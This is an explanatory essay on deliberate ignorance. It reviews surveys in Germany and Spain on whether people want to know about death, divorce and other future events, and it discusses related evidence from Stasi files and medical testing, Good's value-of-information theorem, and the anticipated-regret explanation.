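# Cassandra's regret: why people choose not to know bad news about their future

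## What people decline to know

In Greek myth, Apollo gave Cassandra, a daughter of the king of Troy, the power to foresee the future. When she refused him, he cursed her so that nobody would believe her. She foresaw the fall of the city, her father's death and the hour of her own, but could not prevent them.

Most people say they would turn down even a small part of Cassandra's power to foresee the future. In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero asked roughly two thousand adults in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know today when they will die. Nearly nine in ten said no. Psychologists call this choice deliberate ignorance. It interests both psychologists and economists because much theory assumes that people want any useful information they can get for free.

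Ignorance is deliberate only if the information is free, or costs too little to explain why the person goes without it, and the question matters to the person. Someone who doesn't know the results of a classic car auction because they don't care about classic cars is not deliberately ignorant. The question can concern the past, the present or the future, and the answer may be certain or only probable. People can refuse to know by stopping a friend who is about to tell them, or by never looking.

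Choosing not to know excludes forgetting, which mostly happens without a decision. It also excludes selective reading, because a person who looks only for evidence that agrees with them is still looking for information. Ignorance that other people produce doesn't count either, because the person kept ignorant didn't choose it. For example, tobacco companies worked to keep smokers unaware of the evidence on cancer, and a doctor may keep a diagnosis from a patient.

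Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero distinguish four motives for choosing not to know. The first is to avoid bad news, especially about something a person cannot prevent. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome sequenced on condition that nobody tell him or publish which version he carried of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. The second is to keep suspense, as when parents wait until the birth to learn their baby's sex. The third is to gain a strategic advantage. For example, a pedestrian staring at a phone forces other people to move out of the way. The fourth is to stay impartial, which is why American courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury. The 2017 paper deals only with the first two motives and explains both by the regret people expect to feel if they find out.

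### The surveys in Germany and Spain

The survey company GfK interviewed 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain individually in their homes. It filled quotas so that each sample matched the country's population in age, gender, region and size of settlement. The authors' margins of error, about two percentage points on the questions about death, assume a random sample, which a quota sample is not. The interviewers did not know the hypotheses. Each interview had 24 questions, ten of which supplied the figures below. The authors reported two others separately in *Uncertainty about paternity* (2024).

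Five of the ten questions were about negative events, and the other five were about events the authors class as positive, though the label fits some better than others. For the soccer question, people imagined they were watching a recorded championship match when a friend who knew the result walked in. For the sapphire question, they imagined they had bought a stone in Sri Lanka for 2,000 euros and could not return it.

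| Would you want to know … | Germany: no | Spain: no |
|---|---|---|
| when your partner will die | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| from what cause your partner will die | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| when you will die | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| from what cause you will die | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| whether your marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| how the recorded soccer match ended | 76.9% | 70.4% |
| what you are getting for Christmas | 59.6% | 69.2% |
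| whether there is life after death | 56.9% | 44.6% |
| whether the sapphire is genuine | 48.6% | 54.3% |
| the sex of your child before birth | 40.3% | 34.7% |

On average, 88% of Germans declined to know about a negative event and 56% about a positive one. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *No Spoilers! Most People Don’t Want to Know Their Future*, gives ranges of 86 to 90% for negative events and 40 to 77% for positive ones, but these cover only Germany, and the Spanish figures go somewhat lower. Only 1.1% of Germans and 0.6% of Spaniards wanted to know the answer to everything.

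Some people answered neither yes nor no. Asked whether they would want to know the date of their own death, 4.2% of Germans said yes and 8.2% were uncertain. A third were uncertain whether they would want to know their Christmas presents in advance, and 16% would have let their partner decide whether to find out their baby's sex.

People who didn't want to know about one death tended not to want to know about the others. In Germany, answers about the time and cause of one's own death correlated at .83, and answers about the time of one's own death and one's partner's death at .67. Answers about divorce correlated more weakly with those about death, at .25 to .32. The average correlation among the positive events was only .14, so whether a person wanted a surprise at Christmas was a poor predictor of whether they would test the sapphire.

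The answers on negative events also closely fit a Guttman scale, in which questions line up in a single order, so that anyone who says yes to one also says yes to all the questions after it. Here the order runs from the time of the partner's death, which the fewest people want to know, through the other death questions to divorce. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 patterns of answers, and the scale permits six of them. Reproducibility is the share of answers that fit the order. In Germany, 262 of the 5,080 answers on negative events broke it, which gives a reproducibility of 1 − 262/5,080, or .95, above the .90 that Louis Guttman, who devised the method, required. On positive events, 1,679 answers broke the order, which gives .67. The Spanish results were almost the same, at .94 and .65.

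The .95 is less impressive than it looks, because 88% of the answers on negative events were refusals, so guessing that everybody refuses everything would already get 88% of them right. Guessing the most common answer to each question gets about 61% right on the positive events. The correlations are therefore better evidence, and they do show the difference between negative and positive events. This is probably because the four death questions are nearly the same question, and a person who expects to suffer from one piece of terrible news will expect to suffer from the next, while the pleasure of suspense depends on the particular event. The positive questions are also varied, and those about life after death and a doubtful gemstone have little to do with spoiled surprises. The three that do (the match, the presents, the baby) correlate a little better with each other in Germany, at .20 to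 .27.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero chose events that seemed likely to produce refusals and left out those where knowing appears to have only advantages, such as next week's lottery numbers. Because of this selection, they rightly call their result an "existence proof" for these ten events. The 88% is not an estimate of how often people turn down information in general.

The questions about death and divorce are also hypothetical. Nobody can supply the date, so choosing whether to know it has no consequences. Some people were probably imagining the partner too, since 992 of the 1,016 Germans answered the question about when their partner will die, although only 411 were married. The sapphire question doesn't fit the paper's own definition, which requires the answer to be free, because the test costs 50 euros. Someone who cannot return the stone may decline the test just to save the money.

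### Whether people act as they say

Parents can actually find out the sex of an unborn child, so their choices offer a check on the survey answers. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite two studies. Kooper, Pieters and colleagues (2012), in *Why Do Parents Prefer to Know the Fetal Sex*, gave a questionnaire to 400 Dutch women having amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, mainly to rule out Down syndrome. Of the 210 who filled it in, 65 (31%) did not want to learn the sex. In Boston, Shipp, Shipp and colleagues (2004), in *What Factors Are Associated with Parents’ Desire To Know the Sex*, collected 1,340 questionnaires at an ultrasound center. There, 58% of mothers and 58% of fathers had learned the sex or planned to, and the other 42% had declined. The survey figures of 35% for Spain and 40% for Germany fall between the Dutch and American ones. In both clinics, the most common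 reason for waiting was to be surprised at birth.

This evidence is supportive, but weaker than the 2017 paper suggests. Both studies recorded what people had done as well as what they planned to do. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero add that 45% of the Dutch women who already had children had decided not to know the baby's sex before their last birth. But the questionnaire asked only whether the women had known the sex in previous pregnancies, and a woman whose clinic never offered to tell her would also have answered no.

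The share of parents who don't ask their baby's sex also varies widely by place. *A girl or a boy?* (Samuel, Brugeilles and colleagues, 2023) found that at least one partner had asked in 91% of 12,393 couples in a national sample of French births in 2011. Among mothers alone, 11% had not asked, compared with 31% in the Dutch hospitals and 42% in Boston. French medical staff generally offer the information, and asking has become customary. Whether people want to know a baby's sex is a poor guide to whether they would want to know about death or divorce, since the answers hardly correlate (.16 at most in either country).

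The files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, provide a better test because people could actually obtain the painful information in them. The Stasi kept files on millions of people, and at the end of 1991 the parliament of reunified Germany gave them the right to read their own. By the end of 2020, nearly 2.17 million had applied. *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (Hertwig and Ellerbrock, 2022) compares that number with a survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of these, 42% thought that a file on them might exist. If everyone in the country who thought so had applied, there would have been about 5.25 million applications. The actual number was 41% of that, and only 28% of the respondents who suspected a file had asked to see it. These estimates differ, but by either one, most people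 who suspected they had a file did not ask to see it.

Not applying to see a file is not necessarily deliberate ignorance, though. Hertwig and Ellerbrock gave a list of 15 possible reasons to 134 volunteers who believed they had a file and had not applied. The most common reason, chosen by 78.4%, was that the information was no longer relevant to their lives, and 40.3% cited the bureaucracy. Deliberate ignorance requires that the question matters and that the information is free, so neither reason, taken at face value, fits the definition. More than half also feared finding an informer among their colleagues (58.2%) or among friends and family (54.5%).

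The answers may not reflect people's real reasons. Of the 105 people who called the file irrelevant, only one gave no other reason, and 73 also mentioned a possible informer close to them. In longer interviews with 22 other volunteers, one man used the words "relevance" or "relevant" 21 times but also said that such knowledge "can haunt you for a lifetime." Another had filled in the application more than once without sending it. He blamed the paperwork, then almost immediately said he did not want to read who had betrayed him. The participants had answered radio and newspaper appeals, so the percentages do not describe East Germans in general. But the answers suggest that people who call their file irrelevant often mean that reading it would hurt and that they couldn't change what it revealed.

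Far more data are available for medicine. Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, pooled 92 studies and six further datasets, with 564,497 participants in 25 countries. They studied information avoidance, which is broader than deliberate ignorance and covers anything people do to prevent or delay getting available information that they may not want. They counted refusing a test, staying away from the doctor, not coming back for a result, and saying that one would probably avoid the information. Across all conditions, the pooled share of people who avoided information was 30.3% (95% confidence interval 26.5% to 34.1%).

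| Condition | Avoided or likely to avoid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.3% | 12.8–35.7% |
| Cancer | 29.1% | 23.3–34.8% |
| HIV | 31.7% | 24.6–38.9% |
| Huntington's disease | 40.4% | 26.0–54.8% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41.3% | 1.8–80.7% |

We would expect this order if people avoid news they can do nothing about. Diabetes is manageable, while Huntington's, an inherited brain disease, and Alzheimer's have no cure. But the pattern, though plausible, is not yet well established, because the intervals for diabetes and Huntington's overlap and the Alzheimer's figure comes from three studies with 251 participants in total. The Alzheimer's interval ranges from almost nobody avoiding the information to four people in five.

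### Why the medical figure is so much lower

Several differences must contribute to the 58-point gap between 30% in medicine and 88% in the German survey. The German researchers deliberately left out medical tests such as those for HIV and Huntington's, which others had already studied, and chose events they expected people not to want to know about. The medical studies covered the tests and diagnoses that doctors deal with, and for many of those an early answer helps. Someone who learns of an HIV infection, for example, can start treatment. Knowing the date of one's death would help with making plans, but GfK's wording of the question does not suggest that the date can be changed.

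The possible answers also differ. Many people who take a screening test will learn that they are fine, so the test offers a good chance of relief. The question of when one's partner will die has no such answer, and the best possible one is that the death will come late.

The way people are asked also matters. In an interview at home, they can turn down an imaginary offer with a single word. A patient who avoids a real test may have a doctor recommending it and a family asking about the result, which should lower the medical figure. But people also avoid doctors for reasons that have little to do with not wanting to know, which raises the figure. Offer and colleagues found more avoidance among people who expected stigma (a correlation of .36) or felt overloaded with information (.26), and less among those who trusted the medical system (−.25). Ralph Hertwig, one of Offer's co-authors, called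 a deliberate choice not to know only "one possibility" in the Max Planck Society's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* (2025). The share of patients who meet the strict definition of deliberate ignorance is therefore probably below 30%.

Neither project asked the same people both kinds of question, so nobody can divide the 58 points among these causes. Huntington's disease offers some evidence, because its genetic test comes closest to Cassandra's kind of knowledge. A positive result predicts a fatal illness that no treatment can stop. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington’s Disease Choose Not to Learn* reports that only about 10 to 15% of people who know they are at risk have taken the test. The other 85 to 90% are about the same share as refuse to hear the date of their death, and more than twice the 40% in the meta-analysis.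 Some of them may have stayed away because of cost or access. But the meta-analysis counts people's stated intentions as well as their actions, and saying yes to a Huntington's test may be much easier than taking it.

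## Whether refusing free information is irrational

People who turn down a test for Huntington's disease, or the date of their death, seem to break a rule of rational choice. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers a rational person's expected utility. Whether this makes the refusals irrational depends on Good's assumptions.

### Good's theorem

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a person. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the standard theory, a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

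Suppose someone must decide whether to spend their money now or save it for old age. They give themselves a 0.3 chance of a short life and a 0.7 chance of a long one. The utilities here are invented:

| | Short life (0.3) | Long life (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Save | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Find out, then choose | 10 | 8 | 8.6 |

A person who doesn't know how long they will live should save, which gives 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8. If they could find out first, they would spend if their life will be short and save if it will be long, which gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. The difference of 1.8 is the value of the information, or how much better the person can expect to do by learning it before deciding.

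All of the 1.8 comes from the bad news. Someone who learns they will live long saves, as they would have anyway. Someone who learns they will die young spends instead of saving and gains 6, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

Information that couldn't change the decision would be worth nothing here. Spending beats saving only if the probability of a short life is above one half, so if a blood test moved it from 0.3 to either 0.2 or 0.4, saving would remain the better choice. But an imperfect test could change the decision, and one that gave the right answer four times in five, for short and long lives alike, would be worth 0.6.

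Good's proof covers any number of acts and findings. Write P(e) for the probability of a finding e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that finding. A person who decides now must pick one act for all the findings, and can expect at best

max over a of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ], summing over the findings e.

A person who looks first can pick a different act for each finding, and can expect

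Σ P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a | e) ].

For every finding, the best act for that finding is at least as good as the act chosen in advance, so the second average can't be lower than the first. It is higher unless the same act is best whatever the finding. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government trying to maximize the country's total net income. It will do at least as well if it can set the best tax rates for each state separately as it would if it had to set the same rates everywhere.

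The idea is older than Good's paper. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, according to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. L. J. Savage, whose decision theory Good used, thought the result almost obvious, writing that "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*).

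The result is a theorem with premises, though people often treat it as an axiom, perhaps because it looks so obvious. Wheeler calls it "lore" among Bayesians that one should never turn down free information. Looking must be free and must not alter the outcomes or how much the person values them. The person must also start with exact probabilities and be sure that they will revise them correctly and then choose the best act. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) call the theorem a cornerstone of decision theory but also list papers that show it failing when one or another of its conditions doesn't hold.

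Some of the failures are silly. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to light it, he is sure it's dry because he lit it earlier to check.

### When knowing changes how a person feels

The premise that matters most for death and divorce is that knowing doesn't change how good the outcomes are. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader wants suspense and prefers the novel, but would prefer the biography after learning who the villain is. So it is rational for this reader to turn down a free plot summary.

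Bad news can do more harm than a spoiled plot because a person may live with dread until the event arrives. In the example, if dread after learning of a short life lowered well-being by 6, it would cancel the benefit of knowing, leaving the person with 10 − 6 = 4, the same as if they had saved in ignorance. If the loss were greater than 6, ignorance would be better. Relief at good news raises this threshold. If learning of a long life adds 1 to well-being, the loss from dread must be above 8.3 before refusing makes sense.

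The dread caused by bad news should be measured against how the person felt before hearing it, and few people are carefree about dying young. Suppose that being certain of a short life feels 10 worse than being certain of a long one, and that a person with a 30% chance of a short life worries in proportion to the odds, so they already feel 3 worse. Bad news then adds 7 and good news takes away 3, which cancel out on average (0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3), so the information is again worth 1.8. Dread therefore counts against finding out only if people who don't know worry less than in proportion to the odds, perhaps because they can put a 30% chance out of their minds but not a date. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, think this is common. They argue that news attracts attention, so finding out something bad tends to be worse than suspecting it, at least for a while.

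Economists have built such feelings into their models by letting utility depend on beliefs as well as outcomes. In a 2003 model by Botond Kőszegi, a patient who gets a diagnosis can get better treatment but can no longer think of themselves as healthy. The model predicts that people will avoid a diagnosis more when the possible disease is more serious, and that nobody will avoid it if the disease is perfectly treatable. The evidence that Golman and colleagues review partly fits these predictions. When Yaniv, Benador and Sagi asked people about tests for various conditions, 33–47% were willing to take a test if there was no treatment and 80–93% if there was one. The difference is large and in the predicted direction, but some people were still unwilling to be tested for a treatable condition.

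Some people will also pay to avoid knowing. Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses. The share who gave up $10 to avoid the result was 5% for the virus that most participants thought milder and 16% for the sexually transmitted one.

A defender of the theorem can reply that information that makes people miserable isn't free. Wheeler describes this as the usual Bayesian answer to apparent exceptions, which is to find the hidden downside of learning and weigh it against the benefit. The reply saves the theorem, but the theorem then no longer implies that it is irrational to refuse information because you expect it to make you miserable. Most people who don't want to know when they will die probably refuse for this reason.

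### When other people react

Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that ignorance can help in bargaining. Golman and colleagues give the example of a union leader who suspects that the members are tired of a strike. By publicly refusing to meet them, the leader can convince management that the union won't back down.

Wheeler takes a more exact case from the game theorist Martin Osborne. Two players each choose a move without knowing which of two equally likely situations they are in. Player 2 has a safe move that is best on average, so Player 1 can count on it and cooperates, and both get 2. If Player 2 learns which situation they are in, and Player 1 knows this, Player 2 will always do better by switching to a move that suits the situation, which would leave a cooperating Player 1 with nothing. So Player 1 stops cooperating, and Player 2 gets at most 1.5. Player 2 can't prevent this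 by promising to ignore the information, because Player 1 has no reason to believe the promise.

This probably explains few of the refusals in Germany and Spain, because people answered imaginary questions in private and nobody else had anything to react to.

### When people won't act on the news

Good assumed that people who look will then do what is best. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero describe a smoker who would rather not know the cause of their own death. The smoker may fear the news, but may also expect to be unable to quit even after learning that they will die of lung cancer. If so, knowing would bring dread and no benefit. In the spend-or-save example, someone who would keep saving whatever they learned gets 6.8 whether or not they look, so any dread makes ignorance better unless relief at good news makes up for it.

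Information can also tempt people into worse choices. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), whose work Golman and colleagues discuss, consider nonsmokers who overestimate the danger of cigarettes and know that nicotine is addictive. These nonsmokers may avoid accurate figures for fear of being tempted to start. In the spend-or-save example, someone who would take news of a long life as an excuse to spend would also choose not to know, because finding out would lower their expected utility from 6.8 to 4.4.

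People who refuse information because they doubt their self-control are being sensible about their own weakness. If Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero are right that such doubt leads people to refuse it, deliberate ignorance should be less common where people feel in control of their behavior, but the two researchers didn't test this.

### When the probabilities are vague

Good also assumed that a person has one exact probability for everything that matters. Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, describe a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. The doctor knows how common each disease is among such patients, then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighborhoods, but the doctor doesn't know which ones or by how much.

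Suppose that 10% of such patients have tuberculosis. A doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu will be wrong 10% of the time. A doctor who tries to use the address must consider every possible link between address and disease. Everyone with these symptoms in this neighborhood might have tuberculosis, or nobody might, so the probability changes from 10% to anything from 0 to 100%. This happens whatever the address is, and statisticians call it dilation. A doctor who then chooses the rule with the best worst case will toss a coin and be wrong half the time.

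A doctor who updates on everything they learn can't look at the address and then ignore it, as Savage said a person is free to do, and so would do better not to ask. How serious this problem is depends on the rule for choosing with vague probabilities. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show that Good's theorem fails under the plausible existing rules, but they acknowledge that their way of handling a series of decisions is open to dispute.

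Ahmed and Salow argue that looking can hurt even someone with exact probabilities. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions, which a person can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, and two of these are even. The same happens at every position, so a glance always makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" seem twice as likely as the right one, and anyone who looks before betting will lose. The argument assumes that people can be unable to tell exactly what they have seen, which some philosophers deny.

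Neither problem affects a person offered the date of their death. The date would settle the question completely, leaving no vagueness to spread.

### The argument against Becker

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero use their surveys to challenge Gary Becker, the economist who applied rational choice to marriage and family life. In his Nobel lecture, Becker described forward-looking people who "maximize welfare as they conceive it." The two psychologists argue that such people, whatever they want, would be better off knowing when their partner will die. They could work out how much to save for old age and how much time to spend together. They would know when to choose a hospice over chemotherapy that can no longer help, and the family could arrive in time to say goodbye. Knowing about a divorce in advance could likewise reduce the cost of a custody fight. Yet nearly nine in ten people surveyed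 said they would not want to know.

The benefits are real, but the argument doesn't show that the refusals conflict with Becker's phrase. Someone who stays ignorant of the date to avoid the misery of knowing it is maximizing welfare as they conceive it. The refusals do conflict with a further assumption, which Golman and colleagues call standard in economics, that information is valuable only insofar as it leads to better decisions. On that assumption, leaving aside strategy and self-control, nobody should ever prefer not to know.

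As a description of people, the view that information matters only for its use is wrong. The surveys alone don't quite prove this, because someone who saw no use for the date would be indifferent to learning it and might well answer no. The people who gave up $10 to avoid a herpes result weren't indifferent, although some may have wanted to avoid having to tell a partner. Together with the surveys, their choice is good evidence that people care about what they know as well as what they can do with it.

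Counting how many people refuse information can't refute Good's theorem, just as measuring triangles drawn on a globe can't refute Pythagoras's. The surveys can show only that the theorem's premises don't describe the people who answered.

### How refusing can still be a mistake

People may still be wrong to refuse, because they have to guess the dread cost before they hear the news, and they may guess badly. Suppose the person in the example expects a dread cost of 8. They will refuse, because 8.6 − 0.3 × 8 = 6.2, which is less than 6.8. If the dread cost would actually be 3, finding out would give them 7.7, so refusing leaves them 0.9 worse off on average.

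Golman and colleagues think that such mistakes are common, and that knowing the worst often causes less anxiety than suspecting it. Their best example is a study by Smith and colleagues (2009) of patients who had been given an artificial opening for the bowel. Patients whose opening was permanent grew happier over six months, until they were as happy as the general population. Those who might later have the operation reversed started out slightly happier but became more and more miserable. The study shows only that people can adapt better to a certain loss than to an uncertain one, because none of the patients were choosing whether to know something.

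The evidence on how well people predict regret is mixed. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite one experiment in which people who imagined narrowly losing a game expected more regret than actual losers felt, and another in which people expected less regret than they later felt. We don't know how well people predict the dread of learning when they will die, because no study has told participants the true date of their death.

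Refusing information is more likely to be a mistake when people could act on it. According to a study by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) that Golman and colleagues review, people at risk of Huntington's who hadn't taken the test made much the same life decisions as people who knew they didn't have the gene. Those who knew they had it decided very differently. So some of the untested people were probably making plans they would have changed if they had known they had the gene. Fear can also be greatest when acting quickly matters most. Women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing.

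Refusing information may also harm other people. HIV drugs prolong a patient's life and make the patient less likely to infect anyone else, so a person who avoids the test to spare themselves dread may put a partner at greater risk of infection.

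## Anticipated regret as the explanation

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero propose that people decide whether to learn bad news by anticipating regret, the feeling of having made a choice and then learning that the alternative would have been better. In their theory, people imagine how much they could regret finding out, compare it with how much they could regret staying ignorant, and choose the option with the less painful worst case. They don't weigh how likely the news is to be bad, whereas people who refuse bad news out of dread may still do so.

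### How the theory works

Someone who could learn the date of their death can choose to know it or to stay ignorant. The value of each possible answer is how much better or worse off the person expects to be for knowing it, and staying ignorant has a value of zero. News of an early death, for example, would help the person plan the time left but would also make them miserable, so its value is the benefit of planning minus the misery.

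Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero imagine a 50-year-old who assigns a value of −50 to learning that their life will be short, 0 to learning that it will be of about average length and +20 to learning that it will be long. Regret is how far the chosen option falls short of the better one. If the 50-year-old asks how long they will live and learns that they will die early, their regret is 50. If they don't ask and the answer would have been a long life, their regret is 20.

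| | Short life | About average | Long life | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of knowing | −50 | 0 | +20 | |
| Regret after finding out | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Regret after staying ignorant | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The 50-year-old therefore refuses, choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret, and it goes back to L. J. Savage.

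Finding out can cause regret only if the answer is bad, and staying ignorant can cause it only if the answer is good. The person can therefore take a shortcut and consider only the answer with the largest absolute value. If that value is positive, they will want to know, and if it is negative, they won't. For a 20-year-old, who may see little difference between living to 65 and living to 75, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero suggest values of −10, 0 and +10. Finding out and staying ignorant then each have a largest regret of 10, so the 20-year-old is indifferent.

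Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which helps when people can't estimate them, as with the chance that their own marriage will fail. But it can also make people refuse news that is good on average. Suppose the 50-year-old gives a short life a probability of 0.1, an average one 0.6 and a long one 0.3. The expected value of knowing is 0.1 × (−50) + 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 = +1, so someone who weighs the answers by their probabilities would want to know. Someone who follows minimax regret would refuse, even if the chance of a short life were one in a million.

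The regret theory adds only the assumption that people ignore probabilities to an explanation based on dread. The values people place on the outcomes already include the misery of knowing, so regret isn't an additional harm. Someone who weighs the same values by their probabilities will also refuse to know if a short life is likely enough. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people how much they value each outcome and how likely they think it is, and the surveys asked for neither.

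The theory extends to pleasant surprises by counting lost suspense as a drawback of knowing. A soccer fan watching a recorded game might assign −6 to hearing that the home team won, −5 to a draw and −9 to a defeat. The largest of these values is negative, so the fan asks a friend who knows the score not to reveal it. But any sensible rule would lead to the same choice, because every answer is worse than not knowing. The fan's enjoyment of suspense can explain the choice without any appeal to regret.

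### Whether people can regret not knowing

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero require that people who stay ignorant later learn the answer, because otherwise they could never discover that they should have asked. A widow learns when her husband died, and may wish she had known in advance. It is less clear that people can regret not knowing the date of their own death. A patient whose doctor gives them a few weeks to live might regret it, and so might someone who reaches 90 after decades of needless worry, but someone who dies suddenly never will.

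If people couldn't regret staying ignorant, the largest regret from staying ignorant would be zero, and any possible bad answer would be enough to make them refuse to know. Even the 20-year-old would no longer be indifferent. We would then expect more people to refuse to learn the date of their own death than the date of their partner's, but slightly fewer did in both countries. This isn't decisive, because people may find a partner's death worse to think about than their own.

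The theory has the same problem with the sapphire. A buyer who never tests the stone never learns whether it is genuine, and so can't regret leaving it untested. The theory therefore predicts that everyone who would be upset by a fake will skip the test, but about half the people surveyed said they would have the stone tested.

### Risk aversion and insurance

Since the researchers measured neither values nor regret, they tested the theory through four predictions about who chooses not to know. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from people who had not applied to see their Stasi files. Hertwig and Ellerbrock asked 134 of them why, and 22.4% said they knew others who regretted reading theirs. This suggests regret matters to some people, though more than twice as many feared finding an informer.

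Two of the predictions are that people who avoid risk, with gains or with losses, will more often choose not to know. Someone who takes a sure 40 euros over an even chance of 100 usually doesn't learn how the draw would have gone, so they can't regret their caution, whereas someone who gambles and loses can regret the gamble. People with a strong wish to avoid regret should therefore be both careful with money and unwilling to hear about their future. The third prediction is that people who buy voluntary insurance will also more often choose not to know, because they accept a sure loss, the premium, and so avoid the regret of being uninsured when something goes wrong.

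The interviewers offered everyone a choice between a lottery and a series of sure amounts. About 55% were risk averse for gains and 30% were risk seeking. The risk-averse people more often declined to know on all ten questions, by an average of 4.0 percentage points. The gap for losses was 3.2 points and appeared on nine of the ten questions. People with voluntary insurance declined more often in 33 of 40 comparisons (four kinds of policy across ten questions).

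These differences are small, and Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero overstate how precisely they know them. They give the 4.0-point gap a 95% confidence interval of 3.80 to 4.20, which is much too narrow for groups of about 1,100 and 600 people. Even if each person's ten answers were unrelated, the interval would run from about 2.7 to 5.3. Allowing for correlations between answers widens it to roughly 2 to 6, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

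Ordinary risk aversion also predicts that people will choose not to know, which is a larger problem for the regret explanation. Asking for the date of your death is a gamble, because the news may be good or bad, and people who dislike gambles will turn it down whether or not they think about regret. Experiments can separate the two motives by varying what people will find out. In experiments by Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues, 70% of participants preferred the safer of two gambles when they would get feedback only on the safer one. When they would get feedback only on the riskier one, 60% preferred the riskier. Anticipated regret can explain that reversal, but risk aversion alone can't. The surveys in Germany and Spain didn't vary the feedback, so they can't show which motive led people to choose not to know.

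Another weakness of the insurance results is that comparing the insured with the uninsured partly means comparing Germans with Spaniards. About 90% of the people with legal insurance were German, as were 77% of those with personal liability insurance. The only two questions on which people with either policy declined less often than people without it were those about Christmas presents and the sapphire, and Germans declined less often than Spaniards on both. Country can't explain much of the gap for household insurance, which was the largest at 4.1 points, because that policy was about equally common in both countries. But people who insure their belongings may also be older or better off. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero report that insurance still mattered in regressions that included other characteristics, but they don't print the coefficients.

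A later survey casts more doubt on the link with risk. In *Age Differences in Deliberate Ignorance*, Hertwig, Woike and Schupp (2021) gave 13 imaginary choices to 1,910 residents of Germany aged 21 to 99. People who described themselves as willing to take risks were slightly less likely to choose ignorance (a correlation of −.10), but the link almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age and two personality traits. They measured risk-taking with one general question, while the earlier survey used a lottery, so the results don't directly conflict. But a real link between regret and ignorance should probably have shown up in both.

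### Whether people want to know less as the event approaches

The fourth prediction is the time-to-event hypothesis, that people are less likely to want to know as the event approaches. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero derive it by assuming that the differences between possible answers matter more as the event gets closer. For example, values of −10, 0 and +10 at age 20 might become −50, 0 and +20 at age 50.

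Higher stakes alone do not produce this result. If −10 and +10 both grow fivefold, the person is still indifferent, and someone who starts with −10 and +15 will still want to know. Refusal becomes more likely only if the harm from bad answers grows faster than the benefit from good ones. The numbers for the 50-year-old fit this pattern, but nobody measured whether real people's values do.

Older people did refuse to know more often. The share who didn't want to know when their partner would die rose from 87.3% among people aged 18 to 35 to 92.3% among those over 50. The average rise was about 4 percentage points across the four death questions and 6 points for divorce. These results count against the idea that young people are the least interested in knowing because death and divorce seem far away.

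The rise in refusal with age is weak evidence that closeness to the event is the cause. The two psychologists acknowledge that age itself might explain the rise, and their own figures make this likely. Between the youngest and oldest groups, refusal to know about Christmas presents rose from 56.8% to 70.7%, and refusal to know a baby's sex from 28.0% to 48.8%. Yet Christmas is no closer for a 60-year-old than for a 20-year-old, and a 60-year-old is usually less likely to have a baby. Refusal to know the date of one's own death, which is closer for older people, rose only from 86.3% to 87.8%, and this small effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for other characteristics. Refusal on the death questions had less room to rise, but comparing odds, which allows for that, gives a similar result. The odds of refusing were 2.5 times as high in the oldest group as in the youngest for a baby's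 sex, 1.8 times as high for Christmas presents, and 1.1 times as high for one's own death.

Hertwig and colleagues also found that age was the strongest predictor of choosing not to know, which rose by about 3 percentage points per decade of age. This pattern appeared in almost all their scenarios, including ones about the past, such as whether a dead relative had been a Nazi. They suggest that older people may pay more attention to good news and protect themselves from bad news, or may have less time left to use what they learn. People born in different decades may also differ in how much they want to know. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero propose a better test, asking women at several points in a pregnancy whether they want to know the baby's sex.

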